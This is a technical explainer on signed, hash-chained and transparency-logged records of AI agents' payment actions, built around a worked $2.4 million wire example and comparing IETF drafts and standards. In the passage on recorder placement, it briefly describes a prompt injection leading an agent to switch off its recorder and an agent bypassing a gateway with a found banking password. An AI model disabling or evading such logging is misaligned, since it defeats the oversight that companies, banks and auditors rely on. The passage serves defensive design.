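
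A sensible arrangement lets routine payments run under a narrow mandate and requires fresh approval for large or unusual ones. Under Reece's draft, such a requirement would still apply after delegation, and Mondaq recommends pausing for confirmation when the merchant, amount or payment method is unusual. The company could also lower its total, so that the controller has to look at the agent's payments more than once a month.

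### Showing which approval a record contains

Ganesan's action records name the human whose mandate applied and distinguish an action that was simply allowed from one that received fresh approval. To let an auditor check that distinction later, a record should include or point to:

- the mandate and any delegations, with the limits that applied
- the running total at the time of payment
- the fresh approval, if there was one
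- the owner of each signing key, such as the controller, the agent's supplier or the company

The verifier should use the signatures it has checked, rather than the operator's flags, to decide which kind of approval to report. Under AP2, it should keep the open mandate as well as the closed one, because the agent signs the closed mandate when the buyer is absent. For the $18,000 invoice, the record should read "within a mandate signed by the controller", because "approved by the controller" would suggest that the controller had seen the invoice.

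## Hash chains and transparency logs

These records are useful only if the company hands them over. If the manager refused the $2.4 million wire twice before approving it, the company's control software would have signed three records, but the company could withhold the first two from the auditor.

### Three records in a chain

A hash chain makes some omissions visible. Each record includes the hash of the one before it. In Farley's format, this hash covers the whole previous record, including its signature, so even signing the same contents again with a new key breaks the next link. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, another Internet-Draft, also numbers the records from 0:

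```
Record 0: refused, 14:10     previous: none
Record 1: refused, 15:32     previous: hash of record 0
Record 2: approved, 17:24    previous: hash of record 1
```

A verifier with the company's public key checks the signatures, the links and the numbers. What it finds depends on what somebody has done to the records:

| Change | Signatures | Links | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider edits record 1 | Record 1 fails | Record 2 doesn't match record 1 | No gap |
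| The company edits record 1 and signs it again | All pass | Record 2 doesn't match record 1 | No gap |
| The company removes record 1 | All pass | Record 2 doesn't match record 0 | Gap between 0 and 2 |
| The company removes record 2 | All pass | All match | No gap |
| The company edits record 1, then rebuilds and re-signs record 2 | All pass | All match | No gap |

Removing record 2 leaves no trace because each record links only to earlier ones, so record 1 contains no reference to it. The company could present the two refusals in court and claim that nobody approved the wire transfer.

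The last row is just as serious, because whoever holds the signing key can rewrite the history from any point onwards. Rewriting three records would take a fraction of a second.

Toraman requires the verifier to reject any chain that doesn't start at record 0 or that has two records with the same number. If the two records are identical, one is probably a retransmitted copy, but if they differ, the company has signed two histories. The verifier can notice this only if somebody presents both records together.

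### Checkpoints

To detect the last two changes, the bank needs information from outside the presented chain. A checkpoint is a short signed statement of a chain's latest record number and hash. Suppose the company sends the bank a checkpoint at 18:00 with the number 2 and the hash of record 2. That hash depends on every record from 0 to 2. If the company later presents only records 0 and 1, or a rewritten chain, the bank will see that it conflicts with the checkpoint.

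The conflict alone doesn't show whether the company deleted a record, the company signed two histories, or the checkpoint contains a mistake. Toraman therefore tells verifiers to report the conflict without assigning blame. A chain that has grown since the checkpoint does not conflict with it, as long as the checkpoint's hash still appears at the right number. If nobody supplied a checkpoint, the verifier must report that it could not tell whether the end of the chain is missing.

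The bank should keep its own copy of the latest checkpoint rather than rely on the company to supply it. A checkpoint that the company signed at 16:00 would list record 1 as the latest and match the shortened chain. Because Toraman's checkpoints don't expire, the company could still present that one years later.

An unauthenticated checkpoint creates the opposite danger, because anybody could invent one that names a record 3 and accuse the company of hiding that record. A verifier that can't authenticate a checkpoint must report a problem with the checkpoint, not with the chain. Toraman found that the existing verifiers for this format wrongly report a problem with the chain.

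### A log built as a tree

If the bank and the company are in a dispute, a court may not want to rely on the bank's copy either. A transparency log is a list that others can check. Its operator, usually a third party, can only add entries. The best-known examples are the Certificate Transparency logs, which record the certificates that identify websites.

A hash chain could serve as the log, but it would be slow to check. To show that the first entry belongs to a chain of a million, somebody would have to supply data from every later entry. A Merkle tree reduces this to about 20 hashes.

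The IETF's specification for Certificate Transparency, RFC 9162, builds the tree from two kinds of hash:

```
leaf = SHA-256(0x00 followed by the entry)
node = SHA-256(0x01 followed by left hash and right hash)
```

The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a node as an entry. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below the total. With five entries, four go to the left and one to the right:

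```
               root
              /    \
            N3      L4
          /    \
        N1      N2
       /  \    /  \
      L0  L1  L2  L3
```

L0 to L4 are the hashes of entries 0 to 4. Suppose the wire's approval is entry 2. An inclusion proof for it consists of the three hashes L3, N1 and L4, and the bank uses them as follows:

1. Hash the approval to get L2.
2. Combine L2 with L3 to get N2.
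3. Combine N1 with N2 to get N3.
4. Combine N3 with L4 to get the root.

If the result equals the log's root, the approval is in the log. The bank does not need to see any other entry. A forger could put a different approval in the same place only by finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

The proof for entry 4 needs only one hash, N3, because entry 4 sits just below the root. Farley warns that programs that pad the tree to eight leaves would require three hashes and reject a correct proof.

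A proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For a log of a million entries, just under 2²⁰, that is at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds one more hash.

### Registering a record under SCITT

The IETF published two standards for transparency logs in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943; Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) describes the overall system, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942; Steele, Birkholz et al., 2026) defines the format of the log receipt. COSE is a compact binary format for signed data. Both are Proposed Standards and have IETF consensus, unlike the individual drafts about agents.

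SCITT's authors had software supply chains in mind, but a log can accept statements about anything. To register the wire's approval:

1. The company wraps the action record in a signed statement, whose header names the issuer (the company) and the subject (for example, this chain of records).
2. The company's software logs in to the transparency service, SCITT's term for whoever runs the log, and submits the statement.
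3. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key belongs to an issuer it recognises.
4. The service applies its registration policy, which sets any further conditions for entry.
5. The service adds the statement to the log, and only then releases a log receipt.

The service must record its policy in the log and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the checks. The policy can still be very loose. Birkholz and colleagues allow a service to accept every statement from an authenticated issuer.

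Proposals for agents are stricter. In Toraman's format, the record and the envelope around it have separate signatures, possibly from different parties. The service must check both, because if it checked only the envelope, it could issue a log receipt for a forged record. It must refuse the statement if it can't find the key for the record's signature. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the service check each record's number and its link to the previous record. It also requires the company to submit each record within 300 seconds of capturing the action, so the company can't wait longer to see whether the record is embarrassing unless it falsifies the capture time.

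#### Checking a log receipt offline

The log receipt contains the size of the tree, the statement's position, the inclusion proof and the service's signature, but normally not the root. The bank computes the root from the statement and the proof, then checks the service's signature over it. If the receipt included the root, a badly written program might verify the signature without checking that the statement and proof produce that root.

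The bank needs the service's public key beforehand, but it doesn't need a network connection. The company can register the same statement in several logs and attach all the receipts to it.

For agents, this is still mostly a design. Toraman's reference software can't yet produce a statement that meets SCITT's requirements, and nobody has published a reproducible test of registering one of these records with an outside service.

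#### Putting payments in a permanent log

Nobody can withdraw an entry from an append-only log, so the company has to decide what it is willing to disclose before it registers anything. SCITT lets an issuer register a hash in place of a sensitive document. Toraman's profile doesn't allow this because the service has to read the record to check it, although the record should contain only a hash of the payment details. Emirdag notes that the numbers and times of the entries reveal how often an agent acts and when, even without the contents.

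### What a log receipt establishes

A log receipt shows that a statement was in the log when the log service signed the root hash. The company can create its own records alone, but it needs the service to create a receipt.

A log can also help expose backdating, since a record can't enter the log until someone has signed it. Under SCITT, the service records when it added each statement, but log receipts don't have to include that time, so the bank should ask whether this log's receipts do. The order of entries is weaker evidence, since the company may register statements in a different order than it signed them.

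Registration doesn't make a statement true, any more than a signature does.

A log receipt also doesn't show that the company registered everything. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can submit some statements and withhold others. They advise against accepting a statement without a log receipt from a trusted service. This rule works well for website certificates, because a certificate is of little use to its owner if browsers reject it for not being in a log. It would also work for the wire's approval if the bank refused to pay without a log receipt. But the company doesn't need anyone to accept its two refusals, so the rule gives it no reason to register them.

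### Logs that show two histories

A dishonest service could show different parties different versions of the log, which the standards call equivocation. For example, the bank might see the manager's approval as entry 4, while the court sees a refusal. Both log receipts would pass the offline check because the service signed both roots.

An inclusion proof establishes only that a statement is in the version of the log that the service chose to show, as Toraman writes. Emirdag is less accurate in writing that SCITT guarantees that all relying parties see the same version. Birkholz and colleagues require every log to have this property, but a bank that holds one log receipt can't tell whether the service has complied. Emirdag's guarantee depends on the draft's assumptions that the service is honest and that it is independent of the company. According to the draft, the service and the company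 can fabricate or suppress records undetected if they collude.

The remedy starts with a consistency proof, which shows that a later version of the log contains all of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had three entries, and the log now has five. The proof consists of L2, L3, N1 and L4. The auditor combines N1 with L2 to rebuild the old root, then uses all four hashes to rebuild the new one. If the service had altered entry 0 or 1 after the auditor saved the old root, no value of N1 would give both roots. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

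This prevents the service from rewriting the history it has shown to the auditor, but the service can still show the bank a second, equally consistent history. The bank and the auditor have to compare roots to detect this. If they hold different roots for the same number of entries, the service's signatures on those roots prove that it showed them different histories. If their roots cover different numbers of entries, they can ask for a consistency proof between them, which a service with two histories can't provide.

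Somebody also has to read the entries. In Certificate Transparency, monitors regularly download all new entries, and a website's owner can look for certificates it never requested. A bank could similarly look for records under the company's name that the company never mentioned. But the IETF's specification doesn't include a method for comparing different parties' views of a log, and concludes that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Toraman doesn't require monitoring, and describes a company that registers records without it as having "no equivocation defence".

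Monitoring is likely to be harder for payments than for websites. Anyone may read a public certificate log, but Emirdag wants access to agents' records restricted for privacy, so fewer people could notice a second history. Independent organisations could partly solve this by checking each new root and signing it too. The service would then need their help to deceive a bank that checks log receipts offline.

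### Actions that never reach the recorder

Even when its operator is honest and others monitor it closely, a log contains only the records sent to it. If the recording software misses a payment, the next payment it records takes the number the missed one would have had, so the chain has no gap.

Emirdag argues that a gap in the numbers or an odd timestamp will expose suppression even if an attacker controls the recording software. That is true only if the record disappears after it has received its number, because an attacker who makes the software ignore the action leaves no gap or odd timestamp. Emirdag's draft also gives each agent its own chain, so a company could run a second agent under another name and never disclose its chain. Toraman makes no claim about actions outside the part of the system the recorder covers.

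The definition of a recordable action can leave gaps too. Emirdag requires one record for every "material action", such as a payment, a contract or access to regulated data. A payment the manager refused doesn't clearly qualify, so a company could follow the draft and have no record of either refusal.

What a recorder misses depends largely on where it is:

| Location | What it can record | What it can miss | Who usually controls it |
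|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Inputs, intermediate steps and attempted actions | Actions by other programs, and anything after a compromised agent disables it | The company |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Every request that passes through, including those it refuses | Requests by another route, and the agent's reasons | The company |
| The service acted upon, here the bank | Every instruction it receives and what it did in response | Requests the company refused internally, and payments through other banks | The bank |

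A recorder in the agent's process captures the most detail. It can be ordinary code that wraps the language model and records each attempted tool call, whatever the model writes. But if the agent can run commands on the same machine, a prompt injection might lead it to switch the recorder off.

Farley's design puts the recorder in a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. The agent can't edit the gateway's records as long as the gateway runs separately from it. But the agent can bypass the gateway if it has another way to reach the bank, for example if it finds the controller's banking password on a server. The company should keep its banking credentials in the gateway and block the agent's other network connections.

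The bank's own records would include the payment made with the stolen password, whichever program sent it. They are the best evidence of which payments went out, but they contain little about why the payments were made. The bank also has its own interests in a dispute.

Comparing two sets of records is better than relying on either alone. If the bank made 61 payments from the account in November and the gateway recorded 60, somebody should investigate the unrecorded payment. The comparison is easier if both sides label each payment with the same reference. Farley's format has an optional field for such a reference, a hash that two systems can compute independently from the same details of the action.

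The comparison still can't reveal the manager's two refusals, because those requests never reached the bank. To cover them, the company could register each request in the log before the manager sees it, and the manager's phone could show only requests that have a log receipt. If the company then hid a refusal, the log would still contain a request with no recorded answer, and an auditor could ask the manager what happened.

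## Record formats and their status as standards

An auditor who compares the company's records with the bank's needs to know what each side means by a word such as "executed". The word could mean that the company's controls allowed the $2.4 million wire, that its software sent the instruction, that the bank reported success, or that the supplier has the money.

### Four facts about one wire

Suppose the controller approves the wire, the gateway sends it, and the connection to the bank drops before any reply arrives. At 17:26 the company knows this much:

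| Fact | What the company has | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The controller's approval at 17:24 | Yes |
| Dispatch | The gateway's own record of sending the instruction at 17:25 | Yes |
| Report from another system | No reply from the bank | None yet |
| Effect in the world | Nothing | Unknown |

A record with only a "success or failure" field would force the software to enter one or the other even when the outcome is unknown. A wrong "success" may leave the supplier unpaid without anybody noticing, and a wrong "failure" may lead the agent to send another $2.4 million.

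The last two facts also need separate fields in the record, because the bank might report that it accepted the payment and then reverse it the next morning, or the payment might go through but reach a fraudster's account.

Even people who write specifications can easily miss these distinctions. Toraman reports that reviewers on the SCITT mailing list found that the phrase "real-world outcome" in the first version of that draft covered three claims: that a named person had authorised the action beforehand, that a downstream machine had reported a result, and that the intended physical effect had occurred. The current version treats them separately.

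### The Agent Action Capsule

Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, proposes a record built around the difference between what an agent was allowed to do and what it did. Each Capsule describes one action and how it ended. Simplified, the Capsule for the wire at 17:26 would look like this:

```
action_id:         wire-1
disposition
  decision:        accept
  approver:        human
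  human_disposed:  true
  verdict_class:   timeout
effect
  type:            send_payment
  status:          dispatched
  request_digest:  (hash of the instruction)
  response_digest: (absent)
```

The verdict class records why the action ended as it did, and the effect status records what the company knows about the payment. A timeout before the gateway sent anything would have the same verdict class, but the Capsule would not show a dispatched payment.

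There are five effect statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Hash of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The agent intends the action but has not sent it | Must be absent |
| Dispatched | The agent sent it and has seen no result | Must be absent |
| Confirmed | The software observed a result | Required |
| Failed | The system that ran the action reported a failure | Optional |
| Reverted | Somebody undid an earlier effect | No specific rule |

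"Failed" differs from the verdict class "errored", which means the action ran, something broke, and nobody knows the final state. The company could reasonably retry a wire transfer that failed, but it should ask the bank before retrying one that errored.

The Capsule must also identify the source of the claim that the effect occurred. If the gateway sent the wire itself, the record can label the sending as directly observed. If another program sent the wire and reported it to the gateway afterwards, the record must use a weaker label.

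#### What "confirmed" requires

Suppose the bank's confirmation arrives at 08:05 the next day. The company leaves the first Capsule unchanged and creates a second one that points to it and contains the status "confirmed" and a hash of the bank's reply. A verifier must reject a "confirmed" Capsule that has no such hash.

This prevents a program from mistakenly recording a sent payment as a completed one. But the required check is only that a correctly formed hash is present, so a dishonest company could invent a reply, hash it and pass. Mih's claim that a producer "cannot present an attempt as a completion" is therefore too strong.

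The bank can catch this by hashing its own copy of the reply it sent and comparing the hashes, provided both sides convert the reply to the same JSON first. A court without a copy of the reply can't make that comparison.

An honest company can also record a false confirmation. If an attacker on the network forges a success message, the software will observe it, hash it and correctly write "confirmed" for a payment that never arrived. Mih acknowledges this and relies on later statements from independent sources to contradict the false one.

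#### Records of refusals

Under Mih's rules, the company must create a Capsule for every outcome, including refusals, errors and timeouts. This would cover the manager's two refusals, which Emirdag's rule about "material actions" might not.

When the software sends the first request to the manager at 14:10, it creates a Capsule with the verdict class "hitl_dispatched", meaning that a human has received the request but not answered. When the manager refuses, the software creates a second Capsule with the class "denied", which closes the first. A request with no closing Capsule stays on a list of open items, so an auditor can ask what happened to it.

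If the manager postpones the decision, the record can include a time limit, after which the request either expires or moves to a higher authority. Neither result counts as approval, unlike the default outcomes that counter-sign permits.

The closing Capsule must have the same action identifier as the request. If the request included a hash of the payment the manager was asked about, any payment recorded as its result must have that hash too. Otherwise the company could ask about a $24,000 invoice and use the answer to close a request for $2.4 million. However, the request does not have to include the hash.

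The company has a duty to record refusals, but the bank can't check whether it complied. Mih concedes that a verifier can't distinguish a company that refused an action and recorded nothing from one that was never asked. The draft proposes no record that would make this possible.

#### The flag for human involvement

The field `human_disposed` can be true only if a person acted on the decision. If an automatic policy approved the wire, it must be false. A second field, `approver`, must be "human", "policy" or "counterparty", and it must be "human" if `human_disposed` is true.

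The company's recording software sets both fields. If a policy approves the wire automatically but the software records a human approver and sets the flag to true, the fields still agree, the hash is correct and the signature verifies. A verifier therefore cannot tell from this Capsule that nobody looked at the request.

Mih calls the claim falsifiable from the record alone, but a verifier can only check whether two fields filled in by the same company contradict each other. A verifier could miss even a contradiction, because the draft leaves this comparison out of its numbered list of checks on the grounds that conforming software refuses to create a contradictory Capsule. A dishonest company can write its own software, so Mih recommends making the comparison anyway when other software may have created the record. The bank generally can't tell which software created a record, so it should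 always compare the two fields.

The rule also allows a Capsule with a "human" approver and a flag set to false, so a reader who looks only at the approver field could be misled.

Better evidence has to come from somewhere other than the flag. A Capsule can refer to another document by its type and hash, so the company could cite the controller's co-signature. The bank would still have to obtain that document and check the signature. A verifier that doesn't recognise the document's type must report the reference as unresolved, but may not reject the Capsule for that reason.

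#### Signing and registering a Capsule

A Capsule's identifier is the SHA-256 hash of its contents, and each signer signs the identifier. The company and the bank can therefore both sign the same Capsule without changing it. To register it, the company submits only the identifier, so the log's operator does not see the payment details.

Each signature comes with the signer's public key. Farley banned this practice because a forger can enclose a key too. Mih keeps the enclosed key but requires the verifier to return it, so that the bank can decide whether the key belongs to the company.

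#### Old records and changed models

If the company adopts Capsules in November and imports its October payments, Mih requires it to mark those records as "backfilled" and to give both the time of the action according to the original source and the time of the import. A verifier must reject a record if the two times are identical, because that would make an old action look freshly recorded. A company that wants to deceive can easily evade this check by making the times differ by a second.

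Mih also recommends recording a new "epoch" whenever the company changes its model or its policy. An auditor could then separate payments made by the tested model from those made by the cheaper replacement. But a company that wants to hide the swap could keep the old epoch's name.

### Toraman's profile

Toraman's record contains much of the same information as Mih's, but its format is stricter. It is closed, so a verifier must reject a record that contains any field the draft does not define, whereas Mih's verifiers must tolerate unregistered values in several fields.

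A closed format stops a company from adding a reassuring field such as "carefully reviewed" that one bank's software displays and another's ignores. It also stops anyone from adding a useful field. If the company wants to include the controller's signature, it needs a separate signed document that refers to the record by its hash.

Each record contains exactly one of seven verdicts:

| Verdict | What the company's system recorded |
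|---|---|
| ALLOWED | It permitted the action |
| BLOCKED | It refused the action |
| DEFERRED | Nobody has decided yet |
| EXECUTED | It sent or attempted the action |
| FAILED | Something failed at the company's own control point |
| ROLLED_BACK | The company says it compensated for the action |
| SIMULATED | The action was a simulation |

The company could create an ALLOWED record for the wire at 17:24 and an EXECUTED record at 17:25. None of the verdicts means that the bank confirmed the wire. The bank's reply belongs in a separate document, which the profile describes but does not define.

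A program that translates between the two formats can't match statuses by name alone. A Capsule's "failed" status means that the system carrying out the payment reported a failure, perhaps after the instruction left the company, while Toraman's FAILED refers to the company's own control point. If the program treated them as equivalent, it could record a failure at the bank as a failure at the company.

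#### Fields that suggest a human approved

A value of HUMAN in the field `agent.principal` means that the company recorded the agent as acting on behalf of a human. It doesn't identify anyone, and it doesn't mean that a human approved the wire transfer.

An optional approval field contains a name and a time, both of which the company enters. A record still verifies if it names someone other than the real approver, even someone who never had a signing key. The approval time may be later than the record's own time, and Toraman forbids verifiers to infer the order of events from the two times. A verifier that reports on the approval must state that its only evidence is a name.

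The company could configure its software to create a record only if the named approver had signed. Toraman recommends this, but the record has no field showing that the software checked for the signature, so the bank would have to learn about the check some other way.

Other fields have the same weakness. The company chooses the action's risk class, from LOW to IRREVERSIBLE, and can understate it to avoid a stricter approval rule. A verifier must reject a record that is marked as a simulation in one place and as real in another. But if the company marks a real payment as a simulation throughout the record, the verifier has no evidence that the marking is false.

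#### What the record does not prove

Toraman lists the limits openly. A valid record does not establish:

- that the agent's action was correct, safe or wise
- that the inputs were true or complete
- that the named approver authorised this exact action before it ran
- that the downstream system succeeded
- that any physical effect occurred

The draft adds that a hash of the company's policy doesn't show that the policy was adequate or in force. Any signed approval documents a company keeps have the same limits as Schrock's co-signatures.

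For the downstream result, Toraman cites a companion draft on settlement evidence, which lets a third party check a payment against a public ledger. That could work for a cryptocurrency payment, but an ordinary bank wire doesn't appear on a public ledger, so the bank's own statement remains the main evidence.

### How other formats compare

For the records of coding agents, Kainan and Hershman start from in-toto, an established framework for signed statements about how people and machines produce software. An in-toto statement names its subject, such as a software package, and attaches claims about it. SLSA uses the same structure for build provenance.

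In this proposal, the agent's runtime software keeps a log of each session, including prompts, replies and tool calls. When the work is finished, the software signs one statement that names the outcome and includes the hash of every relevant log. The statement must name an accountable owner and may name reviewers, all identified only by a login or email address. In the worked example, the same person is the owner and the reviewer, so the format does not itself enforce separation of duties.

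This approach suits a code change that several sessions produced together. It is less suitable for the wire transfer, because the signature comes at the end of the process and the bank needs evidence before it pays.

TRACE, which Kainan and Hershman also describe, records one execution. It links the model's identity, a measurement of the running software, the policy, a class of data and a hash of the tool transcript. An auditor could use it to check which model and software prepared the wire. It does not link the execution to the finished code change or release, which is the gap their own proposal is meant to fill.

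| Format | What is signed | What is logged | How human approval appears | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Action Capsule | The hash of the record | One Capsule per outcome; a public log can hold just the identifier | A flag and an approver category, both set by the operator | Individual draft, version 06; pre-1.0 software |
| Toraman's profile | The record, and optionally an envelope around it | A chain of records; a public log receives the whole record | An optional name and time entered by the operator | Individual draft, version 01; software cannot yet register records under SCITT |
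| Farley's signed receipts | The gateway's decision and its details | Decisions, with an optional hash chain | The gateway's "allow" does not by itself show that a human approved | Individual draft |
| in-toto for agent sessions | A statement with the outcome and the hashes of session logs | Prompts, replies and tool calls, in separate files | An optional list of reviewers' logins | Published statement format; the agent version is a proposal not reported in operation |
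| TRACE | A record of the model, software measurement, policy, data class and transcript hash | The tool transcript, represented by its hash | Not among the items Kainan and Hershman list | Version 0.2, not yet ratified |

A bank that wants the controller's own signature would need to ask for a co-signature, such as Schrock's, alongside any of these records.

Some drafts tighten an existing format. Asqav's *An IETF profile for AI agent compliance receipts* describes a draft that builds on Farley's and makes several optional fields compulsory, including the policy hash and the reference that links records of the same action.

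### Matching records of one action

The company records the approval, the gateway records sending the wire, and the bank records the payment, each with its own identifiers. Matching these records by amount and time works unless the company sends two equal payments to the same supplier within a minute.

A hash of the payment details often fails to match one organisation's record of a payment attempt to another's. Toraman's profile lets each company choose how to write down the details before hashing them, so two organisations can get different hashes from identical details. A company may also mix in a secret key to stop outsiders from guessing the amount, and the bank then can't recompute the hash. If the company retries the payment, both attempts may have the same details and therefore the same hash.

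Toraman (2026), in *The NOA Action Digest*, proposes a shared value with a fixed recipe. It combines ten pieces of text:

- a version label
- the hash of the approval record
- the tenant (here, the company's account in the system) and the chain of records
- the action's identifier and its standard name
- the hash of its details
- the identifier and hash of the execution grant, which permits a single attempt
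- a nonce from that grant with at least 128 random bits

The software puts them into canonical JSON and hashes twice:

```
inner  = SHA-256(canonical JSON of the ten values)
digest = SHA-256("NOA-ActionDigest-v0.1-dig:" followed by inner)
```

The fixed text in the second line keeps this hash from being confused with one made for another purpose. The nonce prevents guessing, like the random value in a salted hash.

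All ten values exist before the company sends the wire, so the company can put the digest in the payment's reference field. Later, an auditor can match the payment to its approval:

1. Verify the approval record's signature with an independently obtained key, and recompute the record's hash.
2. Verify the execution grant and its link to that approval.
3. Recompute the digest from those two documents.
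4. Check that the tenant and chain in the documents are the ones the auditor expected. Otherwise, a genuine set of documents from a different company could pass.
5. Compare the digest with the one in the bank's record.

If the wire times out at 17:25 and the company retries at 17:40, the second attempt needs a new grant and nonce, so it gets a new digest. The auditor can then tell whether the bank paid the first attempt, the second or both.

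#### Where matching fails

The digest may not fit in the end-to-end reference of ISO 20022, a widely used format for bank messages. That field allows only 35 characters, while the digest is 32 bytes long and usually written as 64 characters. Shortening the digest would break the exact match. The company could use a longer free-text field, but it would need to be sure that no intermediary could change its contents.

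The parties may also lack the necessary documents. A bank that receives only the digest can store it and compare it with another copy, but needs the approval record and the grant to recompute it.

Schrock's action hash, a Capsule's request hash and Toraman's digest cover different data, so their values won't match even for the same wire. Mih requires treating a comparison as indeterminate unless both sides declare compatible ways of computing the hash.

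Matching digests can also mislead an auditor. Suppose the controller approves a $24,000 invoice and the company puts that approval's digest in the reference field of the $2.4 million wire. The digests match, so to discover the substitution the auditor has to obtain the approved payment details, check them against their hash, and compare the amount and beneficiary with the bank's record. Toraman states that equal digests establish only a correlation and do not show that any payment took place.

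### Published standards and individual drafts

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF does not necessarily support the drafts on its website. A working group may later adopt a draft, which then normally gets a name beginning with "draft-ietf-". Drafts named after their authors are usually individual submissions. An RFC is not necessarily a standard either. RFC 8785, the JSON canonicalisation scheme that Farley, Mih and Toraman all use, is only informational.

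| Text | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| RFC 9943, the SCITT architecture | Published Proposed Standard, June 2026 |
| RFC 9942, the format for log receipts | Published Proposed Standard, June 2026 |
| Agent Action Capsule, version 06 | Individual draft, November 2026 |
| Toraman's profile, version 01 | Individual draft, August 2026 |
| NOA Action Digest, version 01 | Individual draft, August 2026 |
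| Emirdag's profile, version 01 | Individual draft, October 2026 |
| Farley's signed receipts | Individual draft |
| Schrock's authorisation receipts, version 12 | Individual draft, August 2026 |

The published standards do not define what an agent's action record should contain. Six drafts propose definitions, but no working group has adopted any of them.

The IETF's tracking pages list Mih's and Toraman's drafts as individual drafts, with no publication stream and no intended RFC status. The first page of each draft carries the line "Intended status: Standards Track", but this is only the author's aim.

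An unfinished format can change in ways that make older records fail verification. Software that follows Mih's current draft can't verify Capsules in formats older than format 4. Toraman kept the same record structure between versions but added stricter rules, so a record that passed under version 00 may fail under version 01. A company that adopts either format should keep the matching version of the draft and the verifier along with its records, since an auditor may need them years later.

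Patents may matter too. The IETF's history page for the Capsule lists intellectual property disclosures by Mih from 6 July 2026. A company should read their licensing terms before implementing the format.

There has also been little independent testing. Mih lists four implementations of the Capsule, in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust, but one organisation produced them all and also runs their public log service. Their agreement shows that the organisation applied its rules consistently, but it is weaker evidence for the draft than a separate team implementing it successfully from the text would be.

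Mih, Schrock, Bu, Sokolov and Sato, who had written several competing drafts, published a joint draft in November 2026 on how their records should fit together. It is also an individual draft.

### Official work on agents and logging

NIST has started work on agent standards, but the work described here does not set a format for action records. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents, asking the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to trace an agent's action back to the human who authorised it. These are the right questions for the wire, but a concept paper places no duty on the company or its bank.

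The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets a similar minimum for organisations that use the systems.

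Under the original 2024 text, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A company should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on any of these dates.

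An agent that only pays supplier invoices is probably not high-risk, since that use is not on the Act's list. Even for systems on the list, Article 12 does not require signatures, hash chains or public logs, so an ordinary log file could satisfy it.

Some of the drafts are presented as a way to comply with the law. Emirdag maps the fields of that profile to Articles 12 and 19, and Asqav sets a six-month minimum for keeping records of high-risk systems. These mappings are the authors' own readings of the law. Six months would be too short for the auditor who examines the wire two years later, so the company should choose a retention period that covers likely disputes.

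ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have been developing a more general standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. It covers which events a system should record and how to describe them. A company could use it to decide what to log, but would still need signatures and copies held by outsiders to show a sceptical bank that nobody had changed the logs.

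## Computing an assurance level from the evidence

Suppose the record of the $2.4 million wire contains the line `assurance_level: 4`. The company's software wrote the line and the company's key signed it, so a valid signature shows only that the company gave itself a 4. The bank's verifier should compute the level from evidence it has checked, without using the stated level, and then compare the two. A stated level above the computed one is an overclaim. Toraman considers a record containing claims it can't support worse than no record, since a relying party can't tell which claims are supported.

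### From evidence to grades

The bank first needs a scale for each kind of evidence. No published standard provides a set of scales for agents' actions, but the bank could use something like this:

| Grade | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | No valid signature under a key the bank trusts | The company's signature verifies | (not used) |
| Custody of the company's signing key | Unknown, or ordinary software | Secure hardware holds the key | Secure hardware generated the key and never let it leave |
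| Platform | No current evidence, or a mismatch | The host's measurements match | The agent's program and model match too, and the evidence covers this outcome |
| Log | No valid log receipt | A log receipt verifies | Independent witnesses have also signed the log's root |
| Human approval | No valid approval | A signed mandate covers the action | The approver's own key signed this exact action |

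The verifier then works through the evidence:

```
compute_level(record, evidence, trusted_keys, table):

  outcome = check_signature(record, trusted_keys)
  if outcome is not VALID:
      stop and report outcome        # INVALID or UNVERIFIABLE

  grades = {signature: 1, custody: 0, platform: 0,
            log: 0, human: 0}
  findings = []

  for each item in evidence:
      outcome = verify(item, trusted_keys)
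      if outcome is not VALID:
          note outcome in findings
      else if the bank does not recognise this type of item:
          note "unknown type" in findings
      else if item concerns another action, key or machine:
          note "unrelated" in findings
      else if item needs an independent source and has none:
          note "self-attested" in findings
      else:
          kind, grade = look_up(item)
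          grades[kind] = max(grades[kind], grade)

  level = highest level in table whose minimums the grades meet
  if record.stated_level > level:
      note "overclaim" in findings

  return level, grades, findings
```

After the signature check, every other grade starts at 0 and only a verified item can raise it, so missing evidence never raises a grade. A programmer can test this by removing the items one at a time and checking that no grade goes up.

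An item of evidence can pass its own check and still not count towards a grade. A payee check from the company's subsidiary may have a valid signature but fail the independence test. A log receipt for last week's payment may be genuine, but it isn't evidence for the current payment. If several items count towards the same grade, the verifier uses the best one rather than adding them up, since two receipts from the same log provide little more evidence than one.

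The grades alone don't distinguish missing evidence from evidence that contradicts the company's claims. A machine that sends the wrong measurements and one that sends none both get a platform grade of 0, but only the mismatch appears in the findings. To keep a company from benefiting from withholding evidence, the bank can require a platform grade of at least 1 for large wire transfers.

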